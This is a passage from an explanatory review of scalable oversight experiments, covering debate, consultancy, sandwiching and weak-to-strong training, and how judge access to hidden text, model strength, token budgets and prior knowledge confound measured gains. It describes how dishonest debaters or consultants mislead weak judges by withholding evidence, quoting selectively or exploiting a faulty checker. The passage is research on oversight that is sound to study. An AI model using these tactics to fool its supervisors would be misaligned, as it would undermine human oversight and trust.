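# How judge access, model strength and token budgets confound scalable oversight experiments

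## What oversight experiments measure and how a gain can be misattributed

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people, or weak AI models, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. These methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. This works well as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where no rater can reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Raters who cannot judge an answer still rate it, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) predicts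 that this will produce a model that sounds truthful without necessarily being so.

Most proposed remedies give the rater AI help. For example, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them, or one model criticises another's work. Other researchers leave the rater weak and study how well a strong model can learn from poor labels. All of these methods are hard to test, because nobody can score a method on questions whose answers nobody can check. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers they already know and set up the experiment so that the supervisor doesn't know them.

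### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the design that most of these experiments derive from. The design, called "sandwiching", uses a model whose ability on some task lies between that of two groups of people. Researchers look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people who cannot program might train a coding model and try to match a version that software engineers trained.

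Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experiment with three roles. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that has most of the knowledge the task needs but can't be relied on to use it well. Experts take no part until the end, when they grade the outcome. For a first trial, the team relaxed the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts.

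One of their two tasks was QuALITY, which asks four-option questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. They got 48.6% right on their own and 76.8% when they could chat with the model. The model alone got 59.2%. The published accuracy for readers without a time limit is 93.5%.

The measured gain from chatting with the model depends on the baseline. On QuALITY, people who chatted with the model scored 28 points higher than unaided people and 18 points higher than the model alone. But Bowman and colleagues also had the model write twenty chains of reasoning per question and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest. This raised the model's score to 66.9% and cut the gain to 10 points, roughly the figure they put forward themselves. They also left out one participant in each group of five,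 who did far better than the others without help. The one left out on QuALITY scored 89% alone, and including them would have raised the unaided average from about 49% to about 57%. The participants' notes describe asking the assistant for quotes from the passage and checking them, so some of the gain came from quickly searching a story they had no time to read.

Later experimenters used supervisors who knew even less. A reader commenting on Cotra's post had suggested creating non-experts by giving capable people too little time or withholding relevant facts from them. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes the common version, in which a "blind" judge who hasn't read the story plays the non-expert and someone who has read it plays the expert. Many teams also replaced the human non-expert with a weak language model, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did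 in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to save money and iterate faster.

### One debate, one consultancy, one training run

The judge is the person or weaker model that reads a transcript and decides which answer is correct. Debaters and consultants are the stronger parties who write the transcript. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used debate.

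1. The experimenters take a QuALITY question with two candidate answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater. The debaters can read the story and the judge cannot.
2. Both debaters write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, with quotes from the story that a software tool checks word for word.
3. Each reads what the other wrote, and both write again, for three rounds and at most 900 words in all.
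4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Where the judge is a language model it does so twice, with the debaters' order swapped, because such judges have a bias towards one position on the page.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the final verdict matches the correct answer.

A consultancy replaces the two debaters with one consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant an answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions between arguments. Khan and colleagues allowed 300 words per argument, again for a total of 900. They ran every question with both the correct and the incorrect answer assigned, then averaged the two accuracies. A judge that always believes the consultant therefore scores 100% when the assigned answer is correct, 0% when it is incorrect and 50% overall. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as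 Interactive Proof*, observe that much ordinary use has the same structure, since a person questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer.

Weak-to-strong training has no transcript and no judge. Burns and colleagues first train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and they fine-tune (further train on a narrower set of examples) a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on the true labels and use its performance as a ceiling. They report the fraction of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and this ceiling that the student closes.

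### Confounds and control conditions

No accuracy figure says much alone about whether a protocol helps. With language models as judges, Khan and colleagues measured 48% for the judge alone and 76% after a debate, and the interesting quantity is the difference:

$$G = A_{\text{with protocol}} - A_{\text{baseline}}$$

The 28-point gain can be attributed to the two debaters attacking each other only if nothing else changed between the two conditions, but several other things did. The debate judge also had verified quotes from a story it could not otherwise see. It read up to 900 words of argument from a strong model that drafted each argument sixteen times and submitted the most persuasive draft.

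A confound is any difference between two conditions, other than the thing under study, that could change the score by itself. A control condition is a version of the experiment that differs in only one respect, so that the experimenter can measure the effect of that difference. Khan and colleagues, for example, capped every protocol at 900 words, so debate's lead over consultancy cannot come from a longer transcript. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes a similar problem in the wider field, where papers propose many changes at once without testing them separately, when sometimes a single change produced the whole improvement.

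In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a laboratory finds that its judge alone scores 50% on two-option questions about stories the judge has not read. Some weeks later, after replacing the judge with a newer model, the laboratory runs debates on the same questions, gets 75%, and announces a 25-point gain. A sceptical colleague then runs the conditions the laboratory skipped.

| Invented condition | Judge accuracy | Added |
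|---|---|---|
| Old judge, question and answers only | 50% | |
| Old judge also reads the debaters' quotes, without their arguments | 61% | +11 |
| Old judge also reads one debater's argument | 65% | +4 |
| The one-sided argument grows to the full word count of the debate | 68% | +3 |
| The newer judge reads the same material | 71% | +3 |
| The newer judge reads the full debate | 75% | +4 |

Eleven of the 25 points come from letting the judge see some of the story. Four come from hearing one capable advocate, three from the length of the text and three from the better judge. The remaining four come from debate itself, meaning the presence of an opponent.

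The sizes of the middle steps depend on the order in which the colleague takes them. If she had swapped the judge first, the newer model would have known as little about the story as the old one and scored 50%, so the swap would have added nothing. Made later, it adds three points. To measure all such interactions, she would have to run every combination of the four two-way choices, which means sixteen conditions. The last step compares the full debate with a condition that has the same quotes, word count and judge, so it stays at 4 points whatever the order of the earlier steps, although that result holds only for that judge and those stories.

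Small remainders also take more questions to detect. With 200 questions per condition, and treating the conditions as independent samples, a 25-point gap is more than five standard errors, while a 4-point gap is less than one. For the 4-point gap to reach two standard errors, each condition would need about a thousand questions. Running both conditions on the same questions helps, because both then face the same mix of hard and easy questions.

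Published experiments have begun to include such ladders. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) holds the strong model's answer fixed and gives the judge the answer alone, the answer with the model's defence of it, and the answer with a second model's criticism added. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares its debates with a double consultancy, in which two experts each write five turns of argument independently and the judge reads both sets in random order. This comparison isolates the gain from letting the experts answer each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) keeps the debater constant and records each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate, so differences in the gap between judge and debater come from the judge.

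The outcome measure can also introduce a confound. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who describe software in plain language and let a model build it. Scoring the finished code would not distinguish a model that misunderstood the request from one that understood it but made a programming mistake.

### Where the points come from

Judge access, model strength and token budget are among the main sources of gains that can be misattributed to an oversight protocol. Judge access is the evidence the judge can see, such as the quotes in the invented ladder. Model strength matters on both sides, since a better debater or a better judge can raise accuracy under an unchanged protocol. Token budget is the amount of text the models read and write, measured in word fragments called tokens, and it includes drafts that the judge never sees. It overlaps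 with model strength. For example, when Khan and colleagues sampled sixteen arguments and kept one, they used more tokens and got a more persuasive debater.

Prior knowledge, meaning what a model learned in its original training, can bias results in either direction. A judge that remembers the story from its training data does well alone, which leaves less room for any protocol to improve on it. In weak-to-strong training, prior knowledge can instead inflate the gain. A student that has already seen human-level work on the task may need only a hint from its supervisor, and Burns and colleagues warn that this "pretraining leakage" could make a strong model's abilities artificially easy to bring out.

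### What a wrong attribution costs

Suppose the invented laboratory takes its 25-point gain at face value and adopts debate for checking computer code. Its reviewers can already open every file, so the eleven points from the quotes disappear, yet the laboratory still runs two strong models to write at length about each answer. Real experiments show a similar pattern. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat the judge alone when the judge could not see the source article, but had little or no advantage on tasks where nothing was hidden. Elasky and colleagues, working with visible code and logic problems, found a clear benefit over a one-sided defence in three pairings of debater and judge and none in two. If the laboratory then trains on the verdicts, it rewards the model for any wrong answers the judge approves.

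A benefit can also shrink as the strong model improves. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, judges became less accurate as the experimenters made the consultant more persuasive. A laboratory that measured the value of one-sided advice with its current consultant would overstate that value for a more persuasive successor, and could not detect the error from the original experiment alone.

Confounds can hide a gain too. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy when skilled people argued, but found no difference when GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, argued instead. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been too weak at both deception and argument, or that they had not tuned its instructions enough. In either case, a laboratory that had run only the GPT-4 version would have dropped debate because of a fault in its debaters.

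## Hidden passages and the evidence a debate gives the judge

Many debate experiments, including those on QuALITY, make the judge weak by hiding a text that the debaters can read. This setup, called information asymmetry, creates a clear difference between what the debaters and the judge know. The judge then learns about the text only through the protocol under test, so a judge who does better after a debate may simply have seen more of the text.

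### How the design works

The design needs questions that only someone who has read the story can answer. For QuALITY, people read a whole story and wrote questions about it, then new readers tried to answer them, some with no time limit and others with 45 seconds to look at the story. Khan and colleagues used a question only if every untimed reader answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the timed readers answered it correctly. Michael and colleagues also left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle, because a single quote would then decide the debate.

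The stories are science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, so general knowledge is little help. Michael and colleagues asked their judges before each debate how likely each answer was to be correct, and in 91% of debates the probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

Verified quotes give the judge some reason to believe what the debaters tell it about a story it can't read. Software checks that each quote matches the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each quote labelled as verified or unverified and is told to trust only the verified ones. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right. But a match proves only that the words occur in the story. A debater can still quote a character who is mistaken, or end a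 quote just before the text contradicts the argument, and the opponent has to notice.

Experimenters ration the quotes, since two debaters who could quote without limit would eventually copy out the whole story. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, so a round could reveal at most 1.8% of the text. The judge decided when to stop, and paid for every extra round under this score:

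$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and $t$ is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. An extra round is worthwhile only if it raises $p$ by at least about 3.5% of its value, for example from 80% to 83%.

### Finding the lines and arguing about them

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that shows how hard it is to tell evidence from argument. The question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the correct answer quoted a line in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. A judge who reads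 only that line has learned most of what the question is about, and a decent search tool could have found the line.

But the writer defending the bounty-hunter answer quoted the same line and argued that someone working for bounty hunters would talk this way. The judge learned two further facts against that answer from the writer assigned to rebut it. The story never mentions bounty hunters, which no single quote can show, and the ship later explains that its masters want to question and examine the passengers.

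To separate the two contributions, an experimenter needs a condition in which the judge reads the quotes and no arguments. The gain over the judge alone then splits in two:

$$A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{alone}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{quotes}} - A_{\text{alone}})}_{\text{evidence}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{quotes}})}_{\text{argument}}$$

In principle, a good retrieval system could supply the evidence term. The argument term is closer to what people hope for from debate, which is that an opponent makes false claims easier to spot. A study that reports only the total doesn't show how large either term is, and the argument term can be negative.

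Such a condition doesn't fully separate the effect of the quotes from the effect of debate. The judge sees the best lines for both answers partly because the debaters who chose them were competing to win. A neutral model looking for relevant lines might choose worse ones, or better ones.

### When judges could open the story

The first experiments of this kind with human judges left at least part of the story visible. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question. Fourteen freelance writers had read the stories at leisure, written arguments of up to 500 characters for each of two answers, and chosen one to three text snippets as evidence. Workers saw the full story alone, with the snippets, or with both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took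 them to its place in the story.

The team chose each question's wrong option because it had fooled at least three of five timed readers or because most untimed readers had named it the best distractor. In about half of the questions, it met both criteria. Accuracy differed slightly between these groups of questions.

| What the judge saw for 90 seconds | Wrong option met both criteria | Fooled timed readers only | Best distractor for untimed readers only |
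|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding arguments to the snippets lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues interpreted as no clear effect. Workers took a median of 54 seconds with snippets and 69 with the story alone, which fits the idea that a snippet mainly saves the judge search time. In a survey afterwards, workers who reported reading the snippets had been significantly more accurate in the conditions that offered them, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

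Snippets could also mislead workers, who were swayed partly by the number of snippets, whichever answer the snippets supported. Each additional snippet attached to an answer made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to choose it when they saw arguments, and about 3 points more likely when they didn't.

Parrish and her team suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing case. For the two-turn study, they hired ten writers to write counter-arguments with further snippets. In a sample they checked, 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. Sixteen judges, picked for their accuracy from a pilot group of 32, had up to five minutes per judgment and could again see the story. They judged some questions with the story and the snippets, and others with the arguments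 as well. Every condition included snippets because the earlier study had shown that they help.

Judges could also abstain, under a payment scheme that made this worthwhile only when their confidence was below 60%. With the story and snippets, judges were right 74.8% of the time, both before and after the second set of snippets. With the arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. A stricter scheme, which rewarded abstaining below 75% confidence, lowered all the figures because judges abstained more often, and the arguments still didn't help. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was significant. Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the results show no sign of one.

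These results are awkward for debate, but they don't show that arguments are useless when the judge cannot see the story, since a judge who can open the text has less need of an advocate. Parrish and colleagues left open whether debate might help on other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

### When the story disappeared

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and recruited most of their debaters from a university debating team. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though debates were 68% as long and used 61% as much quoted evidence. The team attributed 52% of the errors in human consultancies to consultants withholding the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the lines that a debater with the wrong answer leaves out.

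Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, a leading OpenAI model at the time, and used both human and model judges.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions, but the 60% accuracy for people alone comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Accuracy on debates ranged from 86% to 92% across the earlier trials, each with its own questions and settings, so the choice of questions may account for a few points, but not for a 28-point gain.

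The 89% is weaker evidence because Khan and colleagues ran no human judges with the passage. The figure is the accuracy of QuALITY's annotators on the dataset's whole hard subset. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so they regard 89% as a lower bound on what readers would have scored. The table therefore does not show that a debate is as good as reading the story.

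A debate passes on only part of what a story contains. The model judge scored almost 17 points higher when it read the story than when it read a debate about it, and debate closed only about 60% of the gap between the judge's score alone and its score with the passage.

To separate the effects of evidence and argument, Khan and colleagues compared three kinds of debate in an appendix, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both, as in the standard debate. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotes alone, well above the standard debate. So for this judge the argument term in the equation was negative, meaning that the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because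 debates with arguments are more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

That is probably the paper's most important result for interpreting the 28 points, though it takes up only one paragraph of an appendix. The team ran the comparison only with a model judge, and people might make better use of prose. The crowdworkers' results point the same way as the model judge's, but the crowdworkers could open the story. In the GPT-4-Turbo experiments, 81% of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

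Human judges who chose the wrong answer had most often not seen the right line from the story. Khan and colleagues read every transcript of these failures and often found more than one cause. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, usually missing a line that would have settled the question or repeating one already used. The judge had been inattentive in 25% of those debates and had reasoned invalidly in only 2%. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

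In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, even though the two-turn judges had seen more of the story. The opening statements seem to have contained most of the evidence that mattered.

### Tasks with nothing to hide

If debate helps mainly by passing on hidden text, its advantage should shrink when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Khan and colleagues also tested this. They had two copies of GPT-4 debate answers to questions from ten public benchmarks, with another copy as judge. They compared the judge's accuracy with the best score GPT-4 got by answering directly, with or without examples or step-by-step reasoning. Debate did worse on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models are prone to answer with popular falsehoods.

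They also tried a judge weaker than the debaters, which is closer to the situation scalable oversight addresses. With GPT-4 as the debaters, Anthropic's Claude 2 did no better as a judge than when it answered alone on tasks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The team guessed that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and suggested repeating the test with the next generation of models.

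On MMLU and similar benchmarks, debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded or admitted the error in their reasoning, which Khan and colleagues attributed to training that favours honesty. QuALITY debaters rarely conceded, because long stories offer plenty of quotable lines for a false answer. Comparing QuALITY with MMLU therefore changes the quality of the dishonest debater as well as whether text is hidden from the judge. But concessions make the judge's task easier, so they can't explain why debate failed to help on MMLU.

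Kenton and colleagues ran the fuller comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million model calls in total. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Five other text tasks had no hidden text. They covered exam questions, grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and the standard version of GPQA. The ninth task, MMMU, combined questions with images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

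Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. Each debate lasted three rounds, and on each turn the model wrote four candidate arguments and submitted the most persuasive. Four models served as judges, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone.

| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five text tasks with nothing hidden |
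|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse than alone |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge, even the weakest, did best when it read the text itself rather than judging a debate. On the image task, debate and the judge alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Debate did beat consultancy on both groups of text tasks, so whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. A consultant defending a wrong answer can mislead the judge, a risk that a judge working alone doesn't face.

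Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the informative judges because they are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. A judge identical to its debaters has no expertise gap to bridge, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a transcript. Of the two informative judges, one gained slightly from debate and the other showed no clear gain. The p-value of 0.037 for that gain comes from one of several tests, and a stricter threshold that accounts for testing four judges on the same type of task would be about 0.0125. The team thinks debate gives these two judges a small benefit or none, which seems right.

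The two versions of GPQA come closest to a proper control, because the questions are the same and only the hidden explanation differs. But the explanation gives the debaters both a text to quote and the answer to a question they might not be able to solve. Any difference between the versions could therefore come from the hidden evidence, from better-informed debaters, or from both. Kenton and colleagues also pooled their significance tests by type of task, so they didn't test this pair separately.

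They then read 12 of Gemini Pro 1.5's mistaken verdicts as a judge on the logic task. In 11, the judge had made the logical error itself, often after the debater with the correct answer had pointed out the flaw. On QuALITY, by contrast, human judges had usually gone wrong because the correct debater failed to supply the right quote. People and models may fail in different ways, but it is plausible that when the judge can see the evidence, its own reasoning becomes the weak point, and debate doesn't obviously fix that.

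Debate can still help when the evidence is visible, as it did for some of Elasky and colleagues' pairings of debater and judge.

### A judge that can check a few facts

A small 2026 experiment suggests that showing the judge a little more evidence can make it less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, including their politics and history, and 106 questions that required combining several facts about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and held three debates on each question, each lasting three rounds.

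The judge could not read the description and had no quote checker. Instead, it could ask another model that had the text a fixed number of questions, each about whether the text supported a particular claim. The model could answer yes, no or "not addressed". The figures show how often the judge sided with the dishonest debater.

| Queries allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
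| Llama 3 8B as judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | no result |

A judge allowed one or two queries to a checker did worse than a judge allowed none. With the larger model as judge, errors rose from 6 in 318 debates to about 30. The experimenter read the debates that the judge had got right without queries and wrong with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began when it asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the checker replied "no". In one case the judge asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether it was disputed, so the reply should have been "not addressed". About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors occurred when it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took that as a reason to believe the rest.

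A judge could just as easily make that last mistake with a verified quote. The label means that the words are genuine, but a careless judge may take it to mean that the argument is sound. The crowdworkers who favoured answers with more snippets may have made a similar mistake.

The experiment is too small to support strong conclusions. The faulty replies are partly due to a defect in the checker. The perfect score with 20 queries rests on 39 debates, and a judge with a true error rate of 1.9% would make no errors in 39 debates nearly half the time. The experiment also didn't test the judge without a debate, so it is unclear how many answers the judge could have guessed from their wording. That matters because the larger judge was right 98% of the time with no verified evidence, whereas GPT-4-Turbo did poorly on QuALITY when it had arguments but no quotes. The dishonest debaters may have been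 unusually bad, or the wrong answers may have been easy to recognize without a debate.

### Which controls the studies ran

Three controls help to show whether a gain comes from evidence or from argument. The first gives the judge the quotes without the arguments, to measure the effect of the evidence alone. The second gives the judge the passage, to measure how much a debate loses compared with direct reading. The third uses a task with nothing hidden, which removes most of the retrieval gain and leaves any gain from the arguments. No team has run all three with human judges.

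| Study | Quotes without arguments | Judge with the passage | Tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Yes, with the story for 90 seconds | Only under the time limit | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes, with the story for five minutes | Only under the time limit | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Model judges only | Model judges; borrowed figure for people | Model judges only |
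| Kenton and colleagues | No | Model judges | Model judges, six tasks |

The 88% accuracy of people judging debates between models is the most encouraging result here, but it has the fewest controls. The easiest control to add would be to show judges only the quotes, which the transcripts already contain. Another useful control would be a neutral retriever, a model that has read the story and picks out relevant lines without defending an answer. If judges did as well with its selection as with a full debate, there would be little reason to credit the contest between the debaters for the judges' accuracy.

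### The case for hiding the passage

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge to create an expertise gap. A language model draws on far more information than any one person who supervises it, so supervisors will increasingly hear claims they cannot independently verify. A judge who has never read the story is in the same position, but the experimenters still have an answer key. On this view, a large part of supervision is getting evidence from a better-informed and possibly dishonest party, and a protocol that does this well deserves credit. A search tool is an alternative to such a protocol only when the supervisor has something to search.

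Khan and colleagues add practical reasons for hiding the text. A judge that already knows enough to answer can ignore the transcript, and the experiment then measures nothing about debate. Hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the debaters. It also lets the experimenters use their most capable model as the judge, which makes a poor verdict less likely to result from the judge's inability to follow an argument. They concede that access to information is only one way a stronger model may differ from its supervisor.

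Kenton and colleagues call hiding the passage from the judge an artificial limitation. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning and in creativity, as well as in knowledge. They also doubt that supervisors will have anything like the quote checker. Software can compare a quotation with the fixed text of a story, but a model's knowledge of chemistry is stored in its trained parameters, which contain no text to compare a quotation with.

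The defence justifies hiding the passage better than it justifies using the judge alone as the baseline. A supervisor facing a better-informed model can always ask it for evidence, so debate should be compared with some simpler way of getting that evidence. Khan and colleagues suggest that other fields have their own equivalents of the checker, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. How much of the QuALITY gain carries over to a given field depends largely on whether that field has such an equivalent and whether the judge has the resources to use it.

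## What the judge already knew

A judge that cannot see the story may still answer correctly, because the story was in its training data or because the wording of the question reveals the answer. On tasks with no hidden information, a capable judge may be able to answer most questions correctly before reading any arguments.

### How prior knowledge changes the gain

Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share $k$ of two-option questions and guesses on the rest. After a debate, it is right on a share $d$ of the questions it didn't know. If the debate never talks it out of an answer it knew, then

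$$A_{\text{alone}} = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad A_{\text{debate}} = k + (1-k)\,d, \qquad G = (1-k)\left(d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the judge knows none of the answers ($k = 0$), it scores 50% by guessing between two options, and a debate that raises its accuracy to $d$ = 76% adds 26 points. If the judge already knows 70% of the answers, it scores 85% alone, and the same debate adds only about 8 points because it helps only on the other 30%.

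Measuring a debate's benefit against chance overstates it when the judge already knows some of the answers. A judge that knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 65% alone and 83% after this debate. That is a gain of 33 points over a coin toss, but 18 points over its score alone.

### What the judge-alone baseline can detect

Khan and colleagues ran the judge alone partly to find out whether the questions had leaked into its training data. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%, about what guessing would give, so it was not recalling the answers. Running the judge alone also matters for hidden-text tasks built on general knowledge. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge may not need the hidden article to answer the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, one of their datasets.

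The judge-alone baseline can miss knowledge that the judge recalls only after reading the transcript. A model may have trained on a story but fail to recognise it from a question about an unnamed character. Once the debaters quote a few lines, the model might recognise the story and remember how it ends. The judge alone never sees those lines, so the experimenters would credit the debate for what the judge remembered.

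Michael and colleagues had no judge-alone condition and relied instead on the judges' starting probabilities, which were between 35% and 65% in 97% of debates. This check works well for their judges, who were human. In a footnote, they warn that the stories could be a problem once models do the judging, because the stories are in the public domain and GPT-4 had probably trained on them. This didn't matter while GPT-4 only debated, since the debaters had the story anyway.

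Debate experimenters could borrow existing tests that measure a model's memory directly. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) used a "name-cloze" test, which removes a character's name from a passage and has the model restore it. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got 4% right on average across a collection of novels and none right in 13 of them. Scores on the study's memory tests rose with accuracy at attributing the easiest quotations, where the text names the speaker, but not with accuracy across all quotations. A large model used as a judge would probably remember more.

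### Asking the same judge twice

A separate baseline compares two averages, so it cannot show which judges changed their minds. If a debate corrects ten judges and misleads ten others, the average stays the same. Some experimenters therefore ask each judge for a verdict before and after reading the transcript. This within-judge design records every change of mind and uses each judge as their own control. But the first question may affect the second answer, since people may defend a verdict they have already given, a problem that a separate baseline avoids.

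In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used the within-judge design on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. A firm believer in masks might get one of these wrong, the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides in three-round debates and one assigned side in consultancies, and it could cite reference sources.

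Each protocol produced 448 sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The two conditions started within two points of each other, so that difference explains little of the ten-point gap at the end. But we can't tell from the study whether the gap came from the arguments or the evidence they cited, because there was no condition in which judges read only the cited sources.

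The results are weaker evidence about entrenched beliefs than the recruitment suggests. In the debate sessions, people who accepted the consensus started at 64.2% and sceptics at 62.0%, so their general beliefs hardly affected their answers to specific claims. Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points among believers in the consensus and 5 among sceptics, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

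### A debate with no hidden text

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used model judges, lists measuring judges' prior beliefs as future work. Several of the same researchers took this up in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues. It covers ten scientific and technological developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, with ten specific claims about each. For example, someone who holds the incorrect general belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to reject the specific claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

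Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. It had broader knowledge than the judges but no extra text. Each participant stated a general belief, chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Nobody judged more than one debate, so earlier debates could not influence later judgments. The team aimed for equal numbers of judges with correct and incorrect general beliefs, and randomly dropped some responses where one group was too large. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 judgments across five conditions.

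Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and went from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. Consultancy still raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Two more groups read a debate and gave a second verdict before discussing it, either with other people or with two language models. The table compares all these groups with the COVID-19 study. The counts of changed minds are calculated from the percentages the two teams report.

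| Subject and protocol | Judgments | Right before | Right after | Right, then switched to wrong | Wrong, then switched to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Technology, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
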